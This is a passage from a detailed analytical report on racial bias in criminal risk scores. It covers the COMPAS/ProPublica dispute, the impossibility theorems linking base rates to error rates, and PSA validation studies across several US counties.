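ProPublica had used a different model to argue that the score worked less well for Black defendants. In that model, Black defendants with high scores were rearrested at 2.99 times the rate of Black defendants with low scores, compared with 3.61 times among White defendants. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Flores and colleagues objected that a sample of more than 10,000 people calls for a stricter standard, since even trivial differences become significant in large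 samples.

They also complained that ProPublica had tested the scales only on people awaiting trial. Northpointe had designed its general and violent scales for people on probation or parole. ProPublica replied that the county mainly used the scores before trial. If the scales don't suit pretrial defendants, the criticism applies to Broward County's use of them at least as much as to ProPublica's analysis.

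Both Northpointe and Flores and colleagues objected to counting medium scores as higher risk. Flores and colleagues calculated the error rates both ways:

| Counted as higher risk | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, White | False negative rate, Black | False negative rate, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and high | 42% | 22% | 28% | 50% |
| High only | 14% | 5% | 62% | 80% |

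Northpointe was right that the lower cut-off inflates the false positive rate, but the disparity persists at the higher one. The gap in false positive rates shrinks from 20 percentage points to 9, while the ratio grows from about 2:1 to about 3:1. ProPublica, which found false positive rates of 16% and 5% in its own sample, cited the ratio and called the disparity "starker". Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the range of cut-offs.

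In its reply to the company, ProPublica also argued that COMPAS overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated that of White defendants. The software had rated 59% of Black defendants higher risk, though only 51% had a new arrest, and 35% of White defendants, though 39% had one. This argument is weak because the share of people rated higher risk depends on where the cut-off is set. If only high scores counted as higher risk, COMPAS would appear to underestimate both groups.

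ProPublica also misdescribed its figures twice in these replies. It wrote that 45% of Black defendants with higher-risk scores were misclassified, compared with 23% of White defendants. Those percentages are the false positive rates. Among people with higher-risk scores, 37% of Black defendants (805 of 2,174) and 41% of White defendants (349 of 854) were misclassified.

The other slip concerns the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a higher-risk score multiplies the odds of a new arrest. It was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for White ones. ProPublica wrongly concluded that a White defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score. In the counts, the rate was 59% for White defendants with higher scores and 63% for Black ones. The score raised the odds more for White defendants, but their odds were lower to begin with. Neither slip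 affects the counts.

### An error in the data

ProPublica published its data, which have become perhaps the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness. Three years later, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the data that Northpointe and Flores and colleagues had also missed. The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so only people assessed by 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly dropped people assessed after 1 April 2014 if they had no new arrest, but it kept those who had been rearrested, which wrongly added 998 people to the file.

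Without those 998 people, the share of defendants with a new arrest falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. Barenstein recalculated the other figures by race:

| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Share of low scorers with no new arrest | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
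| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |

The mistake did not affect people with no new arrest, so it could not change the false positive rate, which is calculated only from them. It could have changed the false negative rate, but the 998 extra people had almost the same mix of scores as the other people with new arrests. A little over 60% of each group had a medium or high score.

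The correction therefore leaves ProPublica's main finding in place but changes the share of people with a given score who had a new arrest. Across all races, 52% of people with a higher-risk score had a new arrest, instead of the published 61%. The gap in positive predictive value between Black and White defendants grows from about 4 percentage points to about 6. The correction also weakens ProPublica's claim that COMPAS underestimated the risk of White defendants, since on Barenstein's figures about 32% of them had a higher-risk score and 30% had a new arrest. The arrest rates that Flores and colleagues gave for each risk label are too high for the same reason. The data on violent crime have the same flaw, so the 20% figure for the violence scale is probably too high as well.

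### Why the error rates had to differ

Northpointe and ProPublica could both be right about the counts because the base rate, the positive predictive value and the two error rates depend on one another. Chouldechova published the equation that links them.

In a group of *N* people, a share *p* (the base rate), or *pN* people, have a new arrest. If FNR is the false negative rate, *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them have a higher-risk score. These are the true positives.

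The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with higher-risk scores who are true positives. The rest are false positives, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. If PPV is 60%, for example, there are 40 false positives for every 60 true positives. Since there are *pN* × (1 − FNR) true positives, the number of false positives is *pN* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

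Finally, divide by the number of people with no new arrest, which is (1 − *p*)*N*. The *N* cancels, which leaves the false positive rate (FPR):

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

The equation involves no assumption about how anyone produced the scores. It holds for COMPAS, for the PSA and for a judge who sorts defendants by instinct. The Broward counts confirm it:

| | Black | White |
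|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 1,901/1,795 = 1.059 | 966/1,488 = 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 805/1,369 = 0.588 | 349/505 = 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 1,369/1,901 = 0.720 | 505/966 = 0.523 |
| Product (FPR) | 0.448 | 0.235 |

The false positive rate for Black defendants is 1.91 times the rate for White defendants. This ratio is the product of three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the lower false negative rate among Black defendants, and 0.85 from their slightly higher positive predictive value (PPV).

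If COMPAS had had the same PPV (0.61) and false negative rate (0.35) in both groups, the last two terms of the equation would multiply to 0.416 for each group. With rearrest base rates of 51.4% and 39.4%, the false positive rates would be about 44% and 27%. The difference in base rates alone would therefore produce a gap of 17 points, close to the actual gap of 21.

This is why, as Chouldechova proved, an instrument with equal PPV can't have both error rates equal when base rates differ. One of the two can be equal, but lowering one error rate raises the other. If Black defendants in Broward had the same PPV as White ones (59%), lowering their false positive rate to the White rate would raise their false negative rate from 28% to about 70%.

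Chouldechova's condition is equal positive predictive value (PPV) at a particular cut-off, which is slightly different from calibration. She treated the two as the same in the first version of the paper and separated them in the revision. Two groups can have the same arrest rate at every score and still differ in PPV if one group's higher-risk members mostly score 5 or 6 and the other's mostly score 9 or 10.

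Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem that doesn't need a cut-off. They treated each score as a probability and set three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** among people in each group with a score of 0.3, say, 30% have the outcome.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
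- **Balance for the positive class:** people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend equal false positive and false negative rates to scores that are not split into high and low. Under the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof uses the fact that calibrated scores in a group add up to the number of people with a new arrest. For example, ten people who score 0.3 should include three with a new arrest. Let *p* be the group's base rate, *y* the average score of people with a new arrest and *x* the average score of people without one. Then (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). With the published Broward base rates, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1.059 for Black defendants and 0.649 for White defendants. If people with a new arrest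 averaged 0.6 in both groups, people without one would have to average 0.42 among Black defendants and 0.26 among White defendants. Both groups can have the same *y* and the same *x* only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means that everyone who goes on to a new arrest scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

If the base rates are equal, the conflict disappears, though equal base rates alone don't guarantee equal errors. A court could also meet all three conditions by giving every defendant the same score, but that score would be useless. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even coming close to meeting all three conditions requires base rates that are close to equal or predictions that are close to perfect. Neither was true of COMPAS in Broward, where its AUC was about 0.7.

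### A fault in the score or a burden on defendants

Northpointe defended the unequal error rates as "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. On this reading, Black defendants have a higher false positive rate because a larger share of them have new arrests, and a score that reflects this is working as intended. Changing the scores to equalise the error rates would mean giving different scores to Black and White defendants with the same chance of a new arrest. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. Flores and colleagues argue that police, prosecutors and judges may already be biased, and that abandoning risk scores because of ProPublica's findings could leave Black defendants worse off.

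The other reading is based on how the errors affect defendants. Among defendants who stayed out of trouble, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have received a higher-risk score, and other people's arrests do not make those scores any more deserved. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective, "but from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased."

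Chouldechova calculated this burden for a court that gives the longest permitted sentence to everyone with a higher-risk score and the shortest to everyone else. Among people who would not have been arrested again, the average sentence for Black defendants would exceed that for White defendants by the width of the sentencing range times the gap in false positive rates. For a crime that carries five to nine years, the Broward rates would give these Black defendants about ten extra months on average (4 years × 0.21). If a high score led to help instead of punishment, the same errors would do much less harm.

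Chouldechova found that the gap remained among people charged with misdemeanours who had few or no prior offences, so it did not come only from defendants with long records or serious charges. Among all defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and seriousness of charge reduced the ratio to 1.7.

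The theorems don't show which reading is right. An article in The Washington Post (2016) called the disagreement an ethical question, which is correct for the choice between measures. But some later coverage went too far. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* said that the bias "arises inevitably from the test's design". The design is only part of the explanation, since the base rates come from arrests, which may not measure offending equally well in both groups.

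A more accurate instrument could also narrow the gap in false positive rates. With the published Broward base rates, an instrument with a PPV of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups would have false positive rates of about 21% for Black defendants and 13% for white defendants. The ratio would still be 1.63, but the gap would be 8 percentage points instead of 17, and far fewer people of either race would be wrongly classified as high risk. COMPAS is not responsible for the unequal base rates, but its mediocre accuracy makes the burden on Black defendants larger than it has to be.

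A court could also remove the gap in error rates by giving up equal PPV. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best option in some cases, and notes that one way to do it is to set a separate cut-off for each group. A Black defendant might need a score of 7 to count as higher risk, for example, and a White defendant a score of 5. This would spread the false positives more evenly, but the court would have to treat two people with the same score differently because of their race.

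### Comparing COMPAS with other instruments

Another instrument isn't necessarily fairer than COMPAS just because a study reports a smaller racial gap in its false positive rates than the 21 points in Broward.

The cut-off alone can produce a small gap in false positive rates. Flores and colleagues cut the gap from 20 percentage points to 9 by counting only high scores. If another instrument is validated at a cut-off that only a tenth of defendants reach, the gap in percentage points will almost always be small, because few defendants of either race can be false positives.

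Differences in base rates can also change the gap in false positive rates. Suppose the imaginary COMPAS with a PPV of 0.61 and a false negative rate of 0.35 were used in a county where 45% of Black defendants and 42% of White defendants had new arrests. Its false positive rates would be 34% and 30%. The gap would shrink from 17 points to 4, even though the PPV and false negative rate had stayed the same. Base rates also depend on which outcome a study counts and how long it follows people. ProPublica followed people for two years and counted new arrests of almost any kind. The PSA's scales cover only the time before a case ends, and one of them predicts missed court dates, which ProPublica left out.

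Dividing one group's *p*/(1 − *p*) by the other's gives the ratio of false positive rates that would follow from the base rates alone if PPV and the false negative rate were equal across groups. In Broward this expected ratio was 1.63 for new arrests of any kind, while the actual ratio was 1.91. On the violence scale the expected ratio was 1.62 and the actual ratio was 2.07. A calibrated score usually has a lower false negative rate in the group with the higher base rate, so an actual ratio above the expected one doesn't prove that the scores are miscalibrated. Comparing the two ratios does, however, distinguish a study in which the groups had similar base rates from one in which the instrument itself produced more even errors.

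The cleanest comparison would score the same defendants on both instruments and set each cut-off so that the same share of people counted as higher risk. Each group's base rate would then be the same for both instruments, and any difference in the racial gap would come from the instruments. Where researchers have tested instruments on different people, a reader needs at least each group's base rate, the cut-off and the share of each group above it. Validation studies often report only an AUC for each racial group, which can't replace those figures. In Broward, the AUCs for Black and White defendants differed by only 0.01, while one group's false positive rate was nearly twice the other's.

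## Validation studies of the PSA and other pretrial instruments

Researchers have tested the PSA on released defendants in at least a dozen places. Most of its AUCs fall between 0.6 and 0.7, a little below the 0.7 of COMPAS in Broward County. Most tests found no significant predictive bias by race, but several found that the same rise in score corresponded to a smaller increase in risk for Black defendants than for White ones. Some samples had too few people in one racial group to reliably detect any but very large differences.

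### From jail bookings to a test of bias

*Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment for Fulton* (DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues, 2023) started with the 51,867 jail bookings recorded in Fulton County, Georgia, in 2017 and 2018. It excluded 10,517 that did not involve an adult's new arrest and another 7,446 with poor data. Of the remaining 33,904 people, 13,695 stayed in jail until their cases ended, which left 20,209 in the test sample.

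The researchers then need a score for each person. Fulton County did not yet use the PSA, so researchers there calculated the scores afterwards from jail, court and criminal records, which is possible because the PSA needs no interview. Where a court already uses the PSA, researchers can take the scores that staff gave at the time, but those scores may have influenced which defendants were released before trial and therefore who is in the sample.

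Next, they follow each person from release to the end of the case and record any missed court date, new arrest or new violent arrest. The length of this period varies widely. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) found a median of 50 days in the New Mexico county, which includes Albuquerque. With the score and other factors held constant, the odds of a new arrest were 3.7 times as high for people who were free for ten weeks or more as for people who were free for two weeks or less. If one racial group's cases take longer, that group will have more arrests at the same score even if its members behave no differently from week to week.

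With scores and outcomes in hand, researchers calculate the AUC, usually for the whole sample and then for each racial group. To test for predictive bias, they fit a series of four regressions. The first predicts the outcome from race alone, the second from the score alone and the third from both. The fourth lets the effect of the score differ by race:

**log odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × White + *c* × score + *d* × (White × score)**

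"White" equals 1 for a White defendant and 0 for a Black one. The odds are the chance of the outcome divided by the chance of no outcome, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. The line for Black defendants has intercept *a* and slope *c*, because the two terms containing "White" are zero. The line for White defendants has intercept *a* + *b* and slope *c* + *d*.

- ***c*** shows how much the odds rise with each extra point. If it is zero, the score does not predict the outcome.
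- ***b***, in the third model, shows the gap between White and Black defendants with the same score. If it is positive, White defendants have the outcome more often, and a single line for everyone would overstate the risk of Black defendants.
- ***d*** shows whether an extra point means the same in both groups. If it is positive, the odds rise faster with the score among White defendants.

In the fourth model, *b* is the gap at a score of zero. The PSA's scales start at 1, so nobody has that score, and *b* has to be read together with *d*. Studies usually report these coefficients as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 1.14 means 14% higher odds.

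An instrument passes if *b* and *d* are both close to zero. It can pass even when one group has much higher scores and a much higher false positive rate, as in the invented county split into two groups.

The selective labels problem affects all of these calculations. Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen (2020) explain in *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL* how it can make a good instrument seem to predict less well than it does. If judges respond to high scores by detaining the riskiest of the high scorers, those left in the sample are safer than high scorers as a whole. The researchers knew of no established way to correct for this. The problem can also distort comparisons by race if judges are more willing to release high scorers of one race than of the other.

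In Fulton County, at least, judges released people across the whole range of scores. About 38% of the people who stayed in jail had a failure-to-appear (FTA) score of 1 or 2, while 2,176 people with a score of 5 or 6 were released.

### Three scales and three results in Kentucky

Kentucky was the first place to use the PSA, in July 2013, and still provides the largest test of it by race. In *The Public Safety Assessment*, DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues examined 164,597 cases in which a defendant booked by the end of 2014 was released before trial. About 17% of the cases involved Black defendants and 81% involved White defendants. The defendant missed court in 14.8% of cases, was arrested again in 10.6%, and was arrested again for a violent offense in 1.1%.

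The AUCs were 0.65 for FTA, 0.65 for NCA and 0.66 for NVCA. The FTA scale ranked White defendants better than Black ones, with an AUC of 0.66 against 0.61. The rates at each score show where the difference came from:

| FTA score | Black defendants who missed court | White defendants who missed court |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 11.8% | 9.3% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 13.8% |
| 4 | 19.7% | 20.0% |
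| 5 | 26.1% | 26.5% |
| 6 | 31.0% | 32.4% |

Among defendants with a score of 1, Black defendants missed court far more often than White defendants, so the score understated Black defendants' risk. At scores of 3 and above, the two groups missed court at almost the same rate.

In the regression, this appears as a difference in slope. Each extra point raised a Black defendant's odds of missing court by about 34% and a White defendant's by about 50% (1.335 × 1.125 = 1.50). At a score of zero, White defendants' odds were 0.604 times those of Black defendants, and the two lines cross at a score of about 4.3. The straight lines somewhat exaggerate the gap at the top score of 6, where the actual rates differed by only 1.4 percentage points.

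DeMichele and colleagues concluded that the difference would not worsen the treatment of Black defendants. This is reasonable for the FTA scale, because a court that released everyone with a score of 1 or 2 would, if anything, have been more lenient towards Black defendants than their attendance record justified.

They also reported no significant difference between Black and White defendants on the other two scales, but this is true only of the slopes. On the NCA scale, White defendants had 14% higher odds of a new arrest than Black defendants with the same score, a difference that met the study's strict standard of significance. At a score of 3, police rearrested 8.9% of Black defendants and 11.4% of White defendants. The rate for Black defendants was about midway between the rates for White defendants who scored 2 (7.1%) and 3, so the scale overstated the risk of these Black defendants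 by roughly half a point.

The difference was reversed on the violence scale, where Black defendants had about 57% higher odds of a new violent arrest than White defendants with the same score. Such arrests were rare in both groups. At a score of 4, the rates were 2.9% for Black defendants and 2.0% for White defendants.

Psychologists also count a difference in intercept as predictive bias, and by that standard all three scales showed bias in Kentucky. The FTA scale understated Black defendants' risk at low scores, the violence scale understated it more generally, and the NCA scale overstated it. None of these gaps is large compared with the gap in false positive rates in Broward County. But critics of these instruments fear the kind of bias found in the NCA scale, and APPR leaves that result out of its summary of the study, which states that the PSA predicts new arrests equally well for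 both groups.

### How well the scores rank people elsewhere

APPR gives the main results for several of the other counties. Where it reports only a label, "fair" means an AUC of 0.55 to 0.63 and "good" means 0.64 to 0.70.

| Place | Released people or cases | FTA | NCA | NVCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 164,597 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 (scale) |
| Harris County, Texas | over 60,000 | fair | good | fair |
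| Bernalillo County, New Mexico | 22,387 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 (scale), 0.57 (flag) |
| Fulton County, Georgia | 20,209 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 (scale) |
| Kane County, Illinois | over 13,000 | good | fair | fair |
| McLean County, Illinois | 6,345 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.61 (flag) |
| Pierce County, Washington | about 4,100 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.66 (scale) |
| Thurston County, Washington | 3,066 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 (scale) |
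| Lucas County, Ohio | not given | fair | good | fair |

The failure-to-appear (FTA) scale did little better than chance in Pierce County, where a third of released defendants missed court. It reached 0.70 in McLean County, but one item on the scale, missing court in the past two years, correlated more strongly with new missed dates than the full score did.

The violence column mixes two measures. Judges see only a yes-or-no flag, but many of the published AUCs are for the six-point scale behind it. The flag's AUC equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the share flagged among people arrested on a new violent charge and the share flagged among everyone else. In Kentucky those shares were 18% and about 6.5%, so the flag's AUC was about 0.56, compared with 0.66 for the scale. Of the people flagged, 3% were arrested on a violent charge before their case ended.

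In Bernalillo County, the flag had its lowest AUC for Black defendants, at 0.53, compared with 0.56 for Hispanic, 0.59 for White and 0.63 for Native American defendants. An AUC of 0.53 means that the flag was only 6 percentage points more common among Black defendants with a new violent arrest than among those without one. Severson and Ferguson could not rule out that the flag was no better than chance for Black defendants, because the confidence interval ran from 0.47 to 0.59. They also could not show that it worked worse for them than for other groups. Only about 108 of the 1,690 Black defendants had a new violent arrest.

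When Multnomah County, Oregon, adopted the PSA in June 2023, officials decided not to show judges the flag. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) reports that places using the PSA have consistently found that the flag is unreliable and marks too many people as violent.

The two points that the NCA scale adds for being 22 or younger also look doubtful. In Kentucky, being under 23 had no correlation with a new arrest. That alone doesn't prove the points are wrong, because young people have had less time to collect convictions, so one with a short record may be as risky as an older person with a long record. But in Bernalillo County, age was among the least important items even in a model that included the other items. Silver, DeMichele and colleagues (2024), in *Justice involvement prediction as individuals age*, tested the PSA on 31,527 people aged 18 to 68 and found that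 both arrest scales predicted better for older people than for younger ones. They advise courts to consider age when reading those scores.

### Race in the other PSA studies

The Fulton County study compared White people with everyone else, grouped as "people of color". The FTA and NVCA scales had similar slopes in both groups, but the NCA scale had a steeper slope for White people. The predicted chance of a new arrest was close for the two groups at NCA scores of 1 to 3 and then diverged, reaching about 60% for White people and 50% for people of color at a score of 6.

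White people with high scores had more arrests than people of colour with the same scores, so a single prediction line for both groups would predict too few arrests for White people and too many for people of colour. DeMichele and colleagues mistakenly describe this as overprediction for White people and conclude that the PSA did not put people of colour at a disadvantage. The evidence for a difference is weak, though. Only 37 White people with a score of 5 and 13 with a score of 6 had a new arrest, and the actual arrest rates at each score did not differ significantly by race.

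Lucas County, which includes Toledo, showed the same pattern on a different scale, the FTA scale. According to APPR, Black people there had higher predicted rates of missed court dates than White people at the low end of the scale and lower rates at the top. The NCA and NVCA scales predicted equally well for both groups.

On Kentucky's FTA scale, Fulton County's NCA scale and Lucas County's FTA scale, the line is therefore flatter for Black defendants, or for people of colour. Low scores understate their risk relative to White defendants, and high scores overstate it. If courts respond to high scores with detention or close supervision, the errors at those scores do the most harm, and in Fulton County those errors were also the largest.

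McLean County's results are consistent with the pattern of scores distinguishing less well among Black people, but they do not prove it. The FTA and NCA scales both had significantly higher AUCs for White people than for Black people. However, Black residents make up only 8.4% of the county, and the researchers could count new arrests only in the county's own records because the state police had not yet approved their request for statewide data. Greiner and colleagues called the evidence on race inconclusive.

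The same Harvard team studied Kane and Harris counties. In Kane County, according to APPR, they found modest but statistically significant differences between Black and White people on all three scales. Some measures favoured Black people and others favoured White people, and the team would not say that the PSA was equally valid for both. In Harris County, which includes Houston, the NCA and NVCA scales predicted equally well across racial groups. The differences on the FTA scale were either small or inconsistent in direction.

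San Francisco adopted the PSA in May 2016, and the California Policy Lab tested it there in *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports that the study found adequate predictive validity and some need to adapt how the city used the instrument.

Bernalillo County is a useful contrast because it uses the PSA only for felonies and nearly half of its defendants are Hispanic. The failure-to-appear scale had an AUC of 0.66 or 0.67 in all four racial groups. The AUC for the new-criminal-activity scale ranged from 0.62 for Hispanic defendants to 0.67 for Native American defendants, with overlapping confidence intervals. Rates of missed court dates at each score did not differ significantly by race. A later report by the same university gives the study's overall AUC range as 0.58 to 0.69, slightly above the 0.57 to 0.67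 in the original table.

Severson and Ferguson took the similar AUCs as a sign that the PSA was well calibrated, but AUC does not measure calibration. Their regressions are more informative. Compared with Hispanic defendants who had the same score, time in jail and time in the community, Native American defendants had 36% higher odds of missing court and 21% lower odds of a new arrest. The FTA scale therefore understated Native American defendants' risk relative to that of Hispanic defendants, and the NCA scale overstated it. Studies that compare only Black and White defendants can't detect such differences.

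### Six groups and a strict standard

A test for racial bias can also miss bias that affects only some members of a racial group, such as Black women. In *Testing Predictive Biases at the Intersection of Race-Ethnicity and Sex*, DeMichele, Silver and colleagues divided 26,336 people from three counties into White, Black and Hispanic men and women. They don't name the counties, but the dates, locations and results match Fulton, Pierce and Thurston, so this is a closer look at the same evidence, not independent confirmation.

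AUC differed significantly in one comparison. In the county that matches Fulton, the failure-to-appear scale's AUC was 0.60 for Black men and 0.69 for White women. Slope also differed significantly in one comparison, on the new-criminal-activity scale in the same county. Each extra point raised a White man's odds of a new arrest by 73% and a Black man's by about 42%. The lines for the two groups crossed at a score of about 3, so Black men with scores of 4 or more had fewer new arrests than White men with the same scores.

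Finding only two significant results among so many comparisons is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers counted a difference as significant only if p was below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tests. They chose this threshold partly because the sample was large, an argument Flores and colleagues had made against ProPublica. It suits the Kentucky data better than the usual 0.05, but in a small county only very large differences would meet it.

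The Thurston County sample included 226 Black men, 61 Black women and 39 Hispanic women. About two of the Hispanic women and none of the Black women had a new violent arrest, so the researchers could not calculate an AUC for Black women. In Pierce County, the FTA scale had an AUC of 0.50 for White women, no better than chance, and 0.57 for White men. Even with 818 women and 1,905 men, the difference in slope between these two groups did not meet the standard for significance (p = 0.003).

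APPR's statement that there were "no significant differences" by race in Pierce and Thurston counties is therefore accurate but weak evidence of equal prediction. For Black men in Thurston County, the interval for the slope on the FTA scale ran from 31% lower than White men's to 6% higher, measured as a ratio of odds ratios. A difference as large as the one in Kentucky is well within that interval, so the data cannot rule it out.

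The larger studies' results also depend on the significance threshold. At 0.05, the AUCs in Kentucky would have differed significantly by race on all three scales. The FTA and NVCA scales ranked White defendants more accurately, and the NCA scale ranked Black defendants slightly more accurately. In Fulton County, the NCA scale had a significantly steeper slope for White people, and at 0.05 the FTA scale would have too (p = 0.017).

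### The same score in different places

All of these tests compare people within one county or state. They can't show whether a score means the same thing across the country, as its developers intended. Severson and colleagues tested the PSA on 10,872 felony cases from two other judicial districts in New Mexico, and their results can stand beside those from Kentucky, Fulton and McLean:

| Share with the outcome | Kentucky | Fulton | McLean | Two New Mexico districts |
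|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTA score of 1 | 7.5% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 10% |
| FTA score of 6 | 32.1% | 39.3% | 51.8% | 51.5% |
| NCA score of 1 | 3.9% | 13.1% | 4% | 8% |
| NCA score of 6 | 26.3% | 51.7% | 30% | about 40% |

People with the lowest NCA score in Fulton County were more likely to be rearrested than people with a score of 3 in Kentucky, where the rate was 10.9%. Part of the variation between jurisdictions comes from record-keeping, such as the missing statewide arrests in McLean County, and part from differences in how long cases last and how many arrests police make.

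This matters for race because Black defendants are not spread evenly across counties. People of colour made up 84% of the released sample in Fulton County, while Black defendants made up 17% in Kentucky. If researchers pooled the two samples, Black defendants would have a higher arrest rate than White defendants with the same NCA score, even if the two groups had identical rates within each place. A pooled national test could therefore wrongly find bias, or hide it, because of where people live. Local tests avoid this problem but need good data. In the two New Mexico districts, 64.6% of the records had no information on race, so the researchers could not test for racial bias.

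### Virginia, the federal courts, Ohio, Indiana and Washington, DC

When DeMichele and colleagues wrote up the Kentucky results in 2018, they knew of no earlier study that had tested a pretrial instrument for predictive bias, although Virginia and the federal courts had been using their own instruments for years.

The evidence cited for the older pretrial tools mostly concerns accuracy. In 2016 Danner, VanNostrand and Spruance studied the Virginia instrument, the VPRAI, and reported AUCs similar to the PSA's in Kentucky. The researchers who built the federal PTRA had more than 70 possible predictors and an unusually large sample of 565,178 defendants. They wanted a separate federal tool because federal defendants differ from those in other courts, which don't handle immigration charges. PTRA results are therefore weak evidence of how a similar scale would treat Black defendants in a county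 court. Skeem and Lowenkamp did test a federal instrument by race, but it was the PCRA, which officers use after conviction.

Pretrial agencies in Indiana adopted Ohio's pretrial tool, and Lowder and colleagues tested the Indiana version in five counties in 2020. In 2022 they published a multi-site study of differential prediction and disparate impact, which DeMichele and colleagues list among the studies that found little evidence of predictive bias.

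The District of Columbia's Pretrial Services Agency has the same initials as the Public Safety Assessment but uses a different risk assessment instrument. An early version of that instrument had 22 items and covered drug involvement and demographic facts as well as charges and criminal history. Findings about "the PSA's risk assessment" in Washington are therefore not evidence about the nine-factor Public Safety Assessment, or vice versa.

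In 2021 Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues published a systematic review of studies of pretrial instruments. According to DeMichele and colleagues, the review found that the instruments were generally good to excellent predictors, with generally comparable accuracy across racial and ethnic groups. Kentucky's FTA scale is the clearest exception. As in Bernalillo County, comparable accuracy does not show that the scores were calibrated. The review also found little research on differential prediction in other subgroups.

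### Who paid for and designed the studies

Arnold Ventures funded the PSA and much of the research testing it. It paid for the Kentucky study, the Fulton County report and the test across six groups. RTI International's *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment for Thurston* (2023) and its companion report for Pierce County belong to the same Arnold-funded programme. The California Policy Lab discloses that it receives general operating support from Arnold Ventures as well as money for pretrial research. Arnold Ventures also supported the Harvard team's randomised trials of the PSA.

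Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp led the team that built the PSA. The developers also collected the Kentucky data, matched people to their criminal histories and decided which risk factors each person had. DeMichele and colleagues received the finished dataset from the foundation and calculated the scores from it. They could check whether the scores predicted the outcomes, but they could not easily tell whether someone had coded a conviction wrongly.

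The same few people appear throughout this research. VanNostrand co-wrote the 2016 study of the Virginia instrument. Lowenkamp helped develop the federal PTRA and co-wrote the Lucas County study with DeMichele, the PCRA study with Skeem, and the reply to ProPublica that defended COMPAS against the charge of bias. Kristin Bechtel, who also co-wrote that reply, is thanked in the Fulton County report for "insights, feedback, and direction". Sarah Desmarais, who led the 2021 review, has also co-written an article supporting pretrial instruments.

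None of this shows that the numbers are wrong. DeMichele, Silver and colleagues state that they had no part in developing the PSA and no personal stake in it. The Lucas County researchers reported that they could not replicate an earlier study of the same county, which researchers who wanted only good news would probably have left out. The Kentucky study includes the FTA result that critics now cite.

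The choice of test deserves more attention than the funding. Psychologists developed the regression test long before the PSA existed, but it entered research on criminal risk scores largely through papers Lowenkamp co-wrote. DeMichele and colleagues argue in the Fulton report that error rates are not a good measure of bias when base rates differ. Readers who think false positives are what matter, as ProPublica did, will not find an answer in that report. The Lucas County study is an exception because it reported false positives and false negatives by race.

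Studies with other backers provide a partial check on the Arnold-funded ones. The University of New Mexico prepared its Bernalillo County study for the state courts and the county, and its AUCs for missed court dates and new arrests are close to those in the Arnold-funded studies. Its results for violence are worse, mainly because it reported the flag as well as the scale. The courts and the county also have a stake in the findings, since they already use the PSA. The MacArthur Foundation paid for *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025), though two of its three authors also worked on the 2021 review.

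The research teams differ most clearly in how they interpret mixed results. The Harvard team found different AUCs by race in McLean County and called its evidence inconclusive. RTI's researchers found different slopes in Fulton County and different intercepts in Kentucky, and concluded in both cases that Black defendants, or people of colour, were not at a disadvantage.

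## Validation studies of the LSI-R and other instruments used after conviction

Researchers can follow people for years after a conviction, whereas pretrial studies cover only the weeks or months before a case ends. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested PATTERN, the federal prison instrument, and tracked people for three years after release. In that time, 47% of the men were arrested again or returned to federal custody.

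The outcome measured also varies more than in pretrial studies. "Recidivism" can mean a new arrest, a new conviction, a return to prison or probation, or a broken prison rule. *Validation and Application of the LS/CMI in Nebraska Probation* (Jimenez, Delgado and colleagues, 2018) cites failure rates for people on probation ranging from 22% to 65%, a spread due partly to these different definitions. Some outcomes also depend on officials who know the score. A probation officer may watch a high scorer more closely and report violations that would go unnoticed in someone else, which makes the score look more accurate than it is.

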